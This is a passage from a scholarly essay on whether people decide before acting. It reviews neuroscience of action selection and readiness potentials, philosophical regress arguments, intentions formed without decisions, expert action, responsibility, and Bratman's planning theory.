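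The study also provides little evidence of how often commanders take decisions in Bergstra's strict sense. A commander who calls for a second alarm acts in a recognised role and expects others to respond. If a dispatcher logs the call, it also leaves a lasting record. The call could then count as a decision even though the commander recognised what to request within a few seconds, with no alternative in mind. The chief who said he made no decisions was denying that he compared options.

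### Competition between possible movements

Interviews cannot reveal what happens in the half second before somebody moves. On an older view of the brain, perception builds a picture of the world, a central system uses it to decide what to do, and the motor system then plans and carries out the movement. *How action selection can be embodied* calls this the "sandwich model", with cognition as the filling between perception and action, and reports that few scientists would now defend it openly.

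The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed an alternative, the *affordance competition hypothesis*. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a nearby cup. On Cisek's hypothesis, the brain begins to prepare several possible movements at once. While it works out their details, information about goals, surroundings and the drawbacks of each movement strengthens some and weakens others, until one prevails. Selecting an action therefore overlaps with specifying how to perform it. The driver's brain could be preparing both to brake and to accelerate before she has settled on either.

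Some of the support comes from how functions are divided within the brain. *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"* cites the lateral intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain. Different researchers have concluded that this area controls gaze, represents space relative to the body, or represents abstract quantities such as expected utility. A strictly serial account would assign these functions to separate stages.

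The best-known direct evidence comes from Cisek and John Kalaska's *Neural Correlates of Reaching Decisions in Dorsal Premotor Cortex* (2005). They recorded single cells in monkeys trained to reach towards targets. Two targets of different colours appeared in opposite directions and then vanished. After a delay, a colour cue in the centre showed which was correct, and a later signal allowed the monkey to move. Many cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, are most active before a reach in a particular direction. During the delay, cells for both directions were active. Once the colour cue appeared, activity for the correct direction grew and activity for the other died away. The monkeys had apparently begun preparing both movements before they could know which they would need.

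The result depends on averaging over many trials, which leaves another explanation open. If a monkey guesses left on half the trials and right on the other half, the average will show activity for both directions even though the animal never prepared both at once. Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, recorded many cells at the same time to examine individual trials, and found activity that fitted a plan for one target at a time. This weakens the case for simultaneous competition in that region, but it does not restore the old serial model, because a monkey that prepares a guess is still preparing a movement before the cue.

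Experiments on people provide less direct evidence. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* describes a reaching task in which participants sometimes had to cancel the movement. They were slower to start when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one, but better at stopping. The paper's explanation is that competing preparations weaken each other, so each takes longer to trigger a movement and is easier to halt. A simpler explanation is that people who start later have more time to notice the stop signal, whether or not competition caused the delay.

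In all these tasks, the experimenter supplied the options and the subjects had practised with them. The results suggest that choosing among familiar options can overlap with preparing to act, but no one has yet shown whether something similar happens when a commander has to find an option, as on the overpass.

### Changing course during a movement

If choosing overlaps with acting, a movement might begin before the choice is final. Arbora Resulaj and colleagues (2009) found a way to observe this in *Changes of mind in decision-making*. Participants watched a cloud of dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. They showed which way they thought the dots were drifting by moving a handle to a target on that side. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* points out that a handle reveals more than a button because the path of the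 hand is continuous. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand began to move, yet on a small proportion of trials the hand set off towards one target and then swerved to the other.

A common explanation uses an accumulator, a running total of noisy evidence. In a simple version, the total x changes over each short interval Δt according to

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v · Δt + s · √Δt · ε

where v is the average strength of the evidence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, s is the amount of noise, and ε is a fresh random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The hand sets off to the right when x reaches an upper threshold and to the left when it reaches a lower one. This explains why stronger motion leads to faster and more accurate responses. To account for the swerves, Resulaj and colleagues added that evidence takes a few hundred milliseconds to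 work its way through the nervous system. Some of what the eyes took in just before the dots vanished therefore affects the total only after the hand has started, and it can carry the total across a further threshold that reverses the movement.

*Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reports a later version with four participants. Changes of mind tended to be most common when the motion was weak and first responses were more often wrong. They also tended to improve accuracy, so they were not just random hand movements. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) tested 14 people with two or four possible directions. Participants were slower and less accurate with four directions, but changed their minds about as often.

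Late evidence is probably not the only cause of reversals. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that people also reversed their choices when no new evidence arrived after their first response. Most of these reversals followed unusually slow first responses, unlike the reversals in earlier studies, and the researchers inferred that a different mechanism produced them.

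In Bergstra's view, performing an option completes the choice, so a participant who swerves has chosen only the target she reaches. He was not thinking of movements that last under a second, however. It is harder to say when she decided. She may have decided twice, or her hand may have started moving before she had decided.

### Brain activity before the urge to move

The most disputed experiments were about spontaneous movements. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983), Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked participants to flex a hand or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Participants then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the "readiness potential", a slow change in voltage that precedes such movements. When participants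 had not planned ahead, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while they dated the urge to about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain seemed to have started some 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to move.

Many readers concluded that conscious willing does not cause actions. In 2013, Bergstra accepted as apparently established "beyond reasonable doubt" that no conscious cause immediately precedes an action, and turned to the philosopher Marc Slors for an account in which earlier planning still matters.

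By then, however, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) had proposed a different reading of the readiness potential in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. Their accumulator leaks:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k · x(t)) · Δt + c · √Δt · ε

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term k · x is the leak, which grows with the total x, and c sets the amount of noise. Without noise, x would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at x = I/k, and stay there. In the model, this level is a little below the threshold for moving, so the participant moves when a chance fluctuation raises x to the threshold.

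Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many recordings by the moment of movement and averaging backwards. If every movement happens at the top of a random upward drift, the average will show a slow rise beforehand, even if the brain had not begun to prepare any of the movements when the rise began. The commitment to move would then come much later, close to when people report the urge, and the start of the rise would not mark an unconscious decision.

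Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by interrupting people who were waiting to move spontaneously, as in Libet's experiment. A click sometimes sounded at an unpredictable moment, and participants then had to press a button at once. If brain activity fluctuates all the time, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. The recordings before the fastest responses did show a slow drift that resembled the readiness potential and started before the click. Since participants could not predict the click, the drift could not have been preparation for responding to it. The result does not prove that every readiness potential arises this way, but it means we cannot conclude that the brain had already decided just because brain activity came first.

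Flexing a wrist for no reason may also have little to do with the decisions people care about. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked participants to choose between pairs of charities by pressing a button with the left or right hand. In some rounds their choice could direct a 1,000-dollar donation to the charity they preferred, while in others both charities could receive 500 dollars whichever button they pressed. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered.

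Libet's finding therefore may not extend to deliberate choices. This does not prove that conscious thought caused those choices, since the electrodes may have missed earlier brain activity. Both conditions also gave participants two options and a button for each. A driver braking at a red light differs from Libet's participants because she is responding to something, and from the donors because she has no time to weigh what she wants.

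### Is crossing a threshold a decision?

Defenders of discrete decisions can find some support in these models. In an accumulator, commitment happens at a single moment. If something like this precedes every action, every action follows a discrete event, whether or not the agent notices it. That event could be called a decision, which would make decisions common.

There is some evidence that reaching the threshold is an event in the brain as well as in the mathematical model. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), Gabriel Stine and colleagues recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged moving dots and answered with an eye movement. On single trials, activity in the lateral intraparietal area drifted up and down, as expected if it was accumulating evidence. Cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze, fired in bursts. When the researchers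 inactivated part of the colliculus, the monkeys behaved as though the mechanism that detects the threshold had become less sensitive. This suggests that, at least for trained eye movements, something in the brain ends the accumulation.

However, a good fit between an accumulator and somebody's response times does not show that such an event occurred. *A threshold-free model of numerosity comparisons* describes people reaching towards one of two targets to show which quantity is larger. Its model has no threshold for changing direction once the hand has lifted off. Continuous random fluctuations are enough to produce changes of mind in the model, and occasionally double changes, which are also very rare in people (under 0.3 per cent of trials). Resulaj and colleagues had explained the same kind of swerve by a further threshold.

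Even where a threshold exists, crossing it is not decision taking in Bergstra's sense, because it produces no lasting information for anyone to act on. Whether it is a mental decision depends partly on what one requires of a mental decision, which is supposed to end uncertainty about what to do. Libet's participants had no such uncertainty, since they already knew what they were going to do and only the timing was open. On Schurger's model, noise determined the timing. When a participant swerves mid-movement, the first crossing started her movement but left her uncertainty unresolved. Recordings can date these crossings more precisely, but they cannot establish that forming an intention consists in crossing a threshold.

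How much of ordinary activity involves thresholds is an empirical question. In *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, Gustav Markkula and colleagues (2018) modelled steering, which looks continuous, as a series of separate adjustments, each of which starts when accumulated evidence of error reaches a threshold. If they are right, the number of adjustments in a forty-minute drive is a fact about the driver, unlike the 24,000 selections that came from a modeller's choice of time step. Showing that each adjustment is a mental decision would take a further argument, since drivers can make them while thinking about something else.

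## Can someone act intentionally without deciding to?

A driver who corrects her steering while thinking about something else still seems to be steering intentionally. If every intentional act had to follow a decision, she would be making many decisions without noticing them. Some philosophers object that this requirement leads to an infinite regress, since deciding is also something people do, so each decision would need an earlier one. Others point to everyday acts that seem clearly intentional even though the person had nothing to decide.

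### The regress argument

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, attacked a view he called the "intellectualist legend". On this view, somebody who acts intelligently does two things. She considers what to do, as a chef might recite a recipe to himself, and then she does it. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider what to do intelligently or stupidly, which makes three claims hard to hold together:

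1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considered, intelligently, what to do.
2. Considering what to do is itself an act.
3. Some acts are intelligent.

Ryle rejected the claim that an act is intelligent only if the person considered it intelligently beforehand. If that claim were true, a chess player who made an intelligent move must first have considered the move intelligently. Since considering is also an act, she must have considered intelligently how to consider the move, and so on without end. Ryle thought that whether people act sensibly or foolishly depends on how they carry out the act, regardless of what came before it.

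The regress also arises in selecting and applying principles. A man about to save somebody from drowning has to call to mind a relevant principle, not a cooking recipe or a rule of logic, and then apply that general principle to his particular situation. Both steps take good sense. As Ryle remarks, a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles. If good sense consisted in consulting further principles, the soldier would have to select and apply those too.

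Ryle used the same argument against "volitions", the acts of will that some philosophers had placed behind every voluntary movement. If the volition to pull a trigger is voluntary, it must come from an earlier volition. If the agent can't help having the volition, it is odd to call the pull voluntary. Replacing volitions with choices does not help, because a voluntary choice would then have to result from a choice to choose. Ryle also observed, independently of the regress, that most voluntary acts do not follow a state of indecision.

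In 2012, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave a regress argument about acting for reasons. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. A borrower may compare mortgages carefully, for example, because a mistake would be expensive. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, she would have had to deliberate about whether to compare them, and so on. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that it does not help to require only that she would have deliberated if she had had time. They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary.

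They add that such processes are everywhere and that deliberation is a valuable tool of only occasional use. The regress alone does not establish this, because one undeliberated act at the start of each chain would stop it. Evidence about how often people deliberate has to come from studies of what they do, such as Klein's interviews with fire commanders.

### What the argument rules out

The regress refutes any rule requiring every act of a certain kind to follow an earlier act of the same kind. The rule that every intentional act follows a decision is of this type only if deciding is itself an intentional act, as many philosophers think it is. If they are right, some intentional acts are not preceded by a decision, though these may all be mental acts such as deciding.

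Others deny that decisions are actions. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, quotes Galen Strawson, who regards most decisions as a kind of "rational reflex", and Wayne Wu, who regards deciding as the automatic end of deliberation. The Brains Blog's *Mental actions* similarly treats a decision as the moment when accumulated evidence crosses a boundary, which the agent undergoes and does not control. On these views a decision needs no earlier decision, so the regress stops after one step and does not prove that anybody has ever moved without first deciding to.

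Jason Stanley uses a similar reply to defend a version of the view Ryle attacked. He allows that intelligent action requires the agent to call up relevant knowledge, but says that this happens automatically, so people can't do it intelligently or stupidly. Brian Weatherson replies in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) with an example in which a friend asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, who usually spoils parties. Suzy thinks for a minute, remembers that Jack is away in Ohio, and says yes. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to worry about an alien invasion. If that is right, calling up knowledge can be intelligent even when it is automatic.

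Weatherson also uses an exchange between Oscar Wilde and the painter James McNeill Whistler. Wilde said he wished he had made a certain remark, and Whistler replied, "You will, Oscar; you will." Whistler can't have surveyed every possible reply, even unconsciously, because there are infinitely many, so part of his skill must have been in which replies occurred to him. In support, Weatherson notes that most people can recognise a clever reply far more easily than they can produce one. His argument helps to explain how action determination can be intelligent. The fire commander on the overpass thought of the ladder belt but not the rope, and his skill and its limits showed in what came to mind before he evaluated anything.

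Philosophers still disagree about how strong the regress argument is. Weatherson concedes that whether such a regress is impossible is a tricky question. A review of Arpaly and Schroeder's later book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls their version of the argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents have several defences left. For instance, an opponent could exempt deliberation from the rule. She would then have to explain why people can think for a reason without deliberating first but can't walk to a shop for a reason without deliberating first.

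### Intentions acquired without a decision

Mele (2018) makes a more direct argument from an ordinary case in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*. He uses "deciding" to mean the mental act of forming an intention, and holds that people do this only when they are uncertain what to do. When he arrived at his office one morning, he was not at all uncertain what to do at the door. He intended to unlock it and did, but he had not decided to. He calls such an intention "passively acquired", meaning only that he came to have it without any act of forming it.

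Passively acquired intentions also prevent a regress in Mele's own theory. As Shepherd explains, Mele thinks a decision is an intentional act partly because the agent already intends to decide what to do. If every intention came from a decision, that intention would need an earlier decision, which would need another intention, and so on. Hugh McCann avoids the regress differently, by holding that decisions are intentional by nature and need no earlier intention. Shepherd objects that this makes it mysterious how agents control what they decide.

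Mele's second example is Filomena, who is waiting at a red light and presses the accelerator when it turns green. Some researchers call only self-initiated movements intentional, which would exclude hers because the light triggered it. Mele and Thomas Nadelhoffer put the case to 202 people online. About 97 per cent agreed that she pressed the pedal intentionally, and about 94 per cent that she intended to. Mele and Nadelhoffer did not ask whether she decided to, so the results support Mele's view that she acted intentionally but don't test his view that she did so without deciding to.

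Mele's definition of deciding requires uncertainty, and neither Mele nor Filomena was uncertain, so someone who thinks intentional action requires deciding can't use that definition to claim that they decided too quickly to notice. A defender of this view could instead count acquiring any intention as deciding. Decisions would then be very common, but people would no longer have to do anything to make one. If the defender claimed that a separate mental act occurs before the key turns, they would only be postulating a decision unless they had evidence for it besides the turning of the key.

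Ordinary speakers may not link deciding and intending as closely as the many philosophers who treat "deciding to do something" and "forming an intention to do it" as synonyms. *Deciding Without Intending* cites a case in which a significant number of English speakers were willing to say that somebody had decided to do something without forming an intention to do it. Mele's door illustrates the opposite, an intention with no decision.

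Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, disputes Mele's claim that such acts are intentional. He argues that habitual, speeded and skilled actions, and actions that come directly from emotion, only seem to be intentional. People so readily explain behaviour, including their own, in terms of beliefs and desires that they do it even when the explanation is false. If he is right, the survey about Filomena may have measured this tendency. Mele would still have unlocked his door without deciding to, but he would not have done so intentionally, in Carruthers's sense of selecting an act in the light of beliefs and desires.

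Some habitual acts seem to lack a matching intention. Romdenh-Romluc, in *Force of Habit*, imagines cycling to a picnic, starting to daydream and turning left along her usual route to work. She soon notices, is annoyed and turns back. She never intended to cycle to work. The turn is the only evidence that she briefly intended to turn left, and that intention would conflict with her continuing intention to go to the picnic. Mele's act at the door differs because it fitted what he meant to do that morning. Douskos (2017), in *Habit and Intention*, argues that habits raise their own problem for the standard causal account and that philosophers should treat them separately from skills. A theory that explains Mele's act may therefore fail to explain the cyclist's turn.

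### Guidance without intervention

Frankfurt's view that agents guide their actions as they happen allows for actions without decisions. In 1978 he illustrated it with a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to intervene and could do so effectively. He meant this as an analogy for the body, whose mechanisms for correcting a movement may have nothing to correct.

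Guidance of this kind consists partly in what the driver would do. She would brake if a child ran into the road and steer if the car drifted. She is ready to do both all the way down the hill, and this readiness is not an event, so a long descent may involve no interventions and no decisions. Her readiness explains why the car is under her guidance, without our having to say that she decides at each moment to leave the controls alone.

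A related test is whether the movement would have been adjusted to different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the climber whose nerves make him drop his companion. He would have loosened his hands in the same way if the rope had been stickier, and he would still have let go if he had noticed that a latch fastened the rope to him. Loosening his grip was therefore not an intentional action.

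Readiness to intervene can't be sufficient for action. Suppose a learner is driving and her instructor has a second brake pedal. Both are ready and able to intervene, but only the learner is driving. Kieran Setiya's account handles this case better because it requires that the agent's desire to do something both cause the behaviour and continue to guide it. The learner's desire to drive does both, while the instructor's wish for a safe lesson has not yet affected the driving.

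Frankfurt wanted his account to cover animals too. He contrasted a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling on strings. The walking spider guides its legs, and Frankfurt could say this without claiming that it decides to move them. John Hyman goes further. According to Bianchi's *On Action and Integration*, Hyman holds that a substance acts whenever it causes a change, and that an action is human when it results from the person's cognitive and motor systems working together. Bianchi criticises Hyman's account of what makes an action human, but the definition shows that a theory of action can leave out intention, the will and the power to choose.

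Brian O'Shaughnessy used the term "sub-intentional" for acts such as idly moving one's tongue around one's mouth. People often do this without being aware of it, for no reason and with no intention. It still seems different from a twitch, since they are doing it and can stop as soon as they notice. Idly moving the tongue is not intentional under any description, so it conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, on which every action either is intentional under some description or results from something intentional.

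One response is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Rigato (2019) classifies self-initiated movements by how far the agent is engaged in producing them, and places some "sub-actional" behaviours below actions proper. On a scale like this, it matters less whether a borderline case like the tongue's movement counts as an action. O'Shaughnessy's examples do show that looking for a decision is a poor way to find out whether somebody is doing something. But the movements are not intentional, so the examples don't show that anybody acts *intentionally* without deciding to. O'Shaughnessy thought people are active when they idly move their tongues, but Shepherd notes that he also denied that decisions are intentional actions.

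### Do experts think while they act?

Hubert Dreyfus held that experts at their best are in a state of "absorbed coping", in which they respond directly to the situation without deliberating, following rules or applying concepts. To support this, he and his brother Stuart had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this view with one reading of the *Zhuangzi*, a classical Chinese text, in which Butcher Ding works effortlessly once he stops thinking about what he is doing.

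Dreyfus also discussed Chuck Knoblauch, the New York Yankees baseball player who began to miss easy throws to first base but could still make difficult ones when he had no time to think. Dreyfus thought that reflection had disrupted his coping. John McDowell replied in 2007 that Knoblauch's trouble came from thinking about the mechanics of throwing, which does not show that he used no concepts when he threw well. On McDowell's view, a person who catches a frisbee is carrying out her idea of a thing to do, and she can say at once what she is doing if asked. She uses concepts in making the catch and does not have to consult them beforehand.

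It is hard to tell what would settle the disagreement between Dreyfus and McDowell. Dreyfus can say that the catcher applies the concept only when somebody asks her, while McDowell can reply that she could not answer so readily if the concept had not already been involved in her action. The chess experiment does not help much, because Kaplan may have had enough attention left while adding numbers to think about some of his moves.

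Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes the psychological claim. In *Thought in Action* (2016) she argues that experts often think about what they are doing as they perform, and that this need not make them perform worse. Some experiments seem to contradict her. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) had experienced footballers dribble a ball around cones. With their better foot, they dribbled worse when they had to monitor which side of the foot had touched the ball than when they had to listen for a particular word. Montero objects that experts would not normally monitor this, so the task may have distracted them from what they usually think about. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that attending to the wrong detail does harm.

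Ryle's example of a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark suggests that Montero could be right even if experts do not decide before every step. The mountaineer tests his footholds, saves his strength and learns from each slip, whereas most people walk along a pavement out of habit. He is thinking about what he is doing, but in Ryle's view he is doing one thing attentively, not planning a step and then taking it. Montero's evidence counts against Dreyfus's claim that expertise excludes thought, but it does not show how often experts resolve uncertainty by forming an intention.

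Experts sometimes appear to make decisions even when they act quickly. Shepherd describes Magic Johnson near the end of a game in the 1987 NBA Finals. Johnson had an open shot, but he was rather far from the basket and six seconds remained, which was too much time. Shepherd says Johnson decided not to shoot. Four seconds later, and much closer, he took a hook shot. Dreyfus could reply that Johnson simply saw that the moment had not come. The film of the game would look the same on either account, so to choose between them, one would have to know whether Johnson was ever unsure.

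Other actions begin before the agent knows exactly what she is trying to do. *Inquiry in Action* argues that people can act intentionally on an intention that is not yet clear, and discover part of what it requires as they go. A painter may set out to fix a picture that looks wrong and learn what was wrong only by repainting a corner. She may have decided to fix the picture, but that decision would not have settled which corner to repaint. She may then work this out by trying things, without making a second decision.

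### The case for decisions

Several philosophers still regard decisions as central to agency. In a passage Shepherd quotes, Gary Watson writes that a human being who never decided anything "would be an agent only in a very truncated sense". R. Jay Wallace thinks the difference between wanting a piece of chocolate cake and resolving to eat it marks the line between what is passive and what is active in our psychological lives. Thomas Pink identifies the will with the capacity to make decisions or form intentions.

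These claims are compatible with Mele's example of unlocking the door. Watson claims only that a person who *never* decided would lack something important. This is plausible, since such a person could not resolve a conflict between career and family by making up her mind, but it doesn't follow that each act of an ordinary agent needs its own decision. Wallace's contrast is more of a problem for the view that people act without deciding, because he treats intentions generally as things people do. Mele's intention to unlock the door is a counterexample, since he acquired it passively, although the unlocking itself was fully active.

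Shepherd raises a problem about how decisions could give agents special control. Someone making a hook shot already intends to make it, and that intention guides her movement. When she is about to make a decision, however, she intends only to decide what to do. President Truman could not have been guided by an intention to decide to bomb Japan, because having that intention would have left him little to decide. A desire to do what is best does not solve the problem, since the agent still has to work out what is best, and deliberating may change her preferences.

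Shepherd's solution relies on the agent's skill in deliberating and on how she directs her attention when she decides. This is a reasonable defence of the view that people control their decisions. However, the skill includes knowing when to stop deliberating, and if stopping always needed a further decision, Ryle's regress would restart. The control that makes decisions important therefore depends on abilities that people must be able to use without deciding to.

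### Settling what happens

According to *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, agents settle what to do by making a decision. Helen Steward uses "settle" in a different sense in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). On her account, agents settle what happens, such as whether, when and how an arm moves, at the time of acting. Someone who decides on Monday to resign on Friday has settled what to do, but whether she will resign is not yet settled in Steward's sense, because she can still change her mind.

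Steward adds that agents settle things by continuing a movement as well as by starting it. Throughout the movement, the agent could stop or do it differently, and by not doing so she settles what happens from moment to moment. She doesn't have to stop, or think about stopping, just as Frankfurt's driver doesn't have to touch the brake. Steward thinks many animals settle things too.

Her theory comes closer than the others to the idea that an agent decides at every step, but it doesn't divide action into steps. If a swimmer settles how her arm moves throughout a stroke, it makes no sense to ask how many times she settled it. Her settling also doesn't need to be a mental event separate from the stroke. A separate event is needed only when she is unsure what to do, for instance whether to turn back before the current gets stronger. She then has to settle that question before she can settle what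 happens, and she usually does so by making a mental decision.

Steward also draws the much more controversial conclusion that if determinism were true, there would be no agents. She argues that an agent can settle a matter only if it could still go more than one way until the agent acts. Under determinism, the state of the world long before the agent's birth would already have fixed what the agent does. This is a third sense of "open", different from the two introduced earlier. The driver's turn can be open for her and for her passenger even if the laws of nature have already fixed it.

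Sean Clancy disputes this step in *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling*. He agrees with Steward that the "weak" deterministic account of settling she considers is unacceptable, but argues that a stronger one is available. Their dispute bears more on the question of whether people settle anything in a deterministic world than on whether settling requires a decision, because one can accept, without taking a side on determinism, that people control a movement by continuing it.

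### Responsibility for undecided acts

The strongest motive for insisting on decisions may be moral. Derk Pereboom, whom Shepherd quotes, explains that people attach special importance to responsibility for decisions because they think responsibility is a matter of control and that agents control their decisions most directly. McAninch (2015) places Christine Korsgaard's theory among related views, which hold that an agent must reflectively recognise her reason for acting if the action is to be properly hers and others are to hold her responsible for it. Arpaly, Schroeder and Peter Railton have objected that this requirement leads to a regress of acts of recognition.

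Weatherson gives a regress argument about praise and blame. Suppose people can deserve blame only for acts that follow a volition to perform them. They can also deserve blame for forming a volition, so that volition would need another before it, and so on. He also thinks the rule is false for a separate reason, which he takes from Angela Smith. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday may deserve blame, although people very rarely forget on purpose.

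In everyday life, people seem to judge fault without asking whether someone performed a volition, or act of will. In one of Ryle's examples, a boy who is supposed to tie a reef knot ties a granny knot. To find out whether it was his fault, we ask whether he had learned to tie reef knots and usually got them right, and whether anything stopped him this time, such as numb fingers or panic. If he knew how and nothing stopped him, it was his fault. In another example, a boy is late for school because his bus broke down, and he ran the rest of the way. His teacher excuses him because he could not have done better.

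Someone who thinks agency requires decisions can trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Mele notes that drunk drivers who lose control of their cars can be responsible for killing people, even if they don't do so of their own free will. A natural explanation is that they had decided to drink or to drive. Tracing works less well for the forgotten birthday. The friend could have written the date in a diary, but she probably never decided not to. If she deserves blame for failing to write it down, she is again being blamed for an omission she probably didn't decide on.

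Arpaly and Schroeder offer an alternative that does not need tracing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that people deserve praise for good actions that come from good will, by which they mean desires for the right things conceived in the right way. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes that Jim is somebody's property. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck sets out to give Jim up but can't do it when the moment comes. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, he deserves praise if he acted out of a desire that people be treated with respect, whether or not he made a new decision on the spot.

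The same authors suggest that addicts deserve less blame partly because habit drives much of their behaviour. Their reviewer is unconvinced and asks whether habit makes cruelty more excusable. It seems not to. A manager who humiliates his staff every morning without ever deciding to may be worse than one who does it once after hesitating. In other cases, not having decided can still reduce blame. A driver who runs a red light while daydreaming has usually done something less bad than one who saw the light and decided not to stop, though the daydreamer is still at fault if she could have paid attention.

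## How can an agent fix its later behaviour in advance?

The friend who forgot the birthday could have written the date in a diary. People often arrange their later behaviour like this, and when the time comes they may act without deciding anything. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how a plan someone makes on Monday can still govern what she does on Friday.

### Plans with gaps in them

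Michael Bratman's *planning theory* (1987) concerns intentions that people form some time before they act on them. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, Van Hees and Roy (2007) explain that a plan, on this theory, is a set of such intentions arranged in levels. A general intention, such as going to Paris, is at the top, and more precise ones, such as taking the train and leaving at 9.15, are beneath it. Plans are usually partial, because people have too little time and memory to settle every detail in advance.

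An agent who has formed an intention tends not to reconsider it unless something unforeseen happens. She also has to work out in time how to carry it out. If she intends to be in Paris, for example, she needs a way of getting there. And she can't rationally combine the intention with another that would stop her carrying it out, or keep it if she believes she can't carry it out.

Suppose Nadia, who lives in Amsterdam, wants to see a concert in Paris on Friday evening. The table extends van Hees and Roy's example with invented details.

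| When | What happens | What Nadia does | Fresh thought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | She is unsure whether the concert is worth the money | Makes a mental decision to go | Yes |
| Tuesday | A friend invites her to a film in Amsterdam on Friday evening | Says no, because she will be in Paris | Hardly any |
| Wednesday | She still has no way of getting there | Compares the train with the plane and books the 9.15 train | Yes, but only about means |
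| Friday, 8.30 | It is time to leave | Puts on her coat, locks the door and cycles to the station | No |
| Friday, 9.05 | The platform has changed | Walks to the new one | Hardly any |
| Friday, 9.10 | The railway cancels her train | Works out whether another would arrive in time | Yes, perhaps about whether to go at all |

On Tuesday, Nadia did not compare the film with the concert. She would have had to if she had ended Monday with only a preference for the concert. Her plan gave her a reason to be at the station by 9.15, but it included nothing about coats, locks or platforms. Her habits and what she saw on the way determined those details.

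Van Hees and Roy show how such plans fit into a decision tree. In their example, an agent first picks a₁ or a₂. If she picks a₂, she gets 40. If she picks a₁, somebody tosses a coin. Heads gives her 100, while after tails she picks again, between a₃, which gives 0, and a₄, which gives 100. Decision theorists define a *strategy* as a rule that names an action for every choice point, including those the agent will never reach. There are four strategies here:

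| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| a₁, then a₃ after tails | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 |
| a₁, then a₄ after tails | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 |
| a₂ (with a₃ at the point she never reaches) | 40 |
| a₂ (with a₄ at the point she never reaches) | 40 |

A *plan of action* omits the points that it makes unreachable, so the last two strategies are the same plan. A *partial plan* can also omit points that the agent may reach. An agent who has settled only on a₁ has a partial plan, and can wait to see how the coin lands before thinking about a₃ and a₄.

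They also state the requirement about means formally. Let M be the smallest set of outcomes that the agent intends, and π(p) the set of outcomes still possible if she follows plan p. She must then intend some plan p, possibly a partial one, for which

π(p) ⊆ M

In other words, following the plan must guarantee what she intends. So somebody can intend to buy a lottery ticket but can't intend to win the lottery. Taken literally, this is too strict for Nadia, who can't guarantee that any train will run. Van Hees and Roy describe an idealised agent who knows the whole tree and can think without effort.

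They find that intentions usually add little to what decision theory already contains for that idealised agent, though they can break ties between equally good plans. Intentions matter more to people, for whom thinking takes time. Pacherie's *Conscious Intentions* summarises Bratman's view that forming intentions lets us put our actions more firmly under the control of deliberation and coordinate them over time. Nadia can think about trains on Wednesday evening, when she has a timetable and nothing else to do, and use the result on Friday.

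### Self-programming and internal decisions

Bratman's theory describes the uses of intentions but does not explain how a plan made on Wednesday produces movements on Friday. The philosopher Marc Slors suggests that when a person consciously wills to carry out a plan, she builds a program that stays in her brain until an unconscious event triggers it. On this view, conscious willing can be among the causes of an action even if no conscious event comes immediately before the action.

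Fred Dretske's distinction between *structuring* and *triggering* causes helps explain this. When somebody lights a lamp by pressing a switch, the press is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's work in connecting the switch to the lamp, perhaps years earlier. Nadia's planning on Wednesday is like the wiring, and the sight of the clock at 8.30 is like the press of the switch.

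Bergstra uses Slors's account to explain his "internalized" decisions, whose outcomes stay in the decider's mind. He prefers the term "control code" to "program", because calling something a program suggests that we understand the mechanism that carries it out. The stored code is the decision outcome, and he sets several conditions on it:

- The code is in the agent's brain, where an unconscious trigger can set it off.
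- The agent can't easily modify it. It stays in place until something triggers it, though she can deactivate it by taking another decision.
- Once triggered, it works whether or not she remembers taking the decision.
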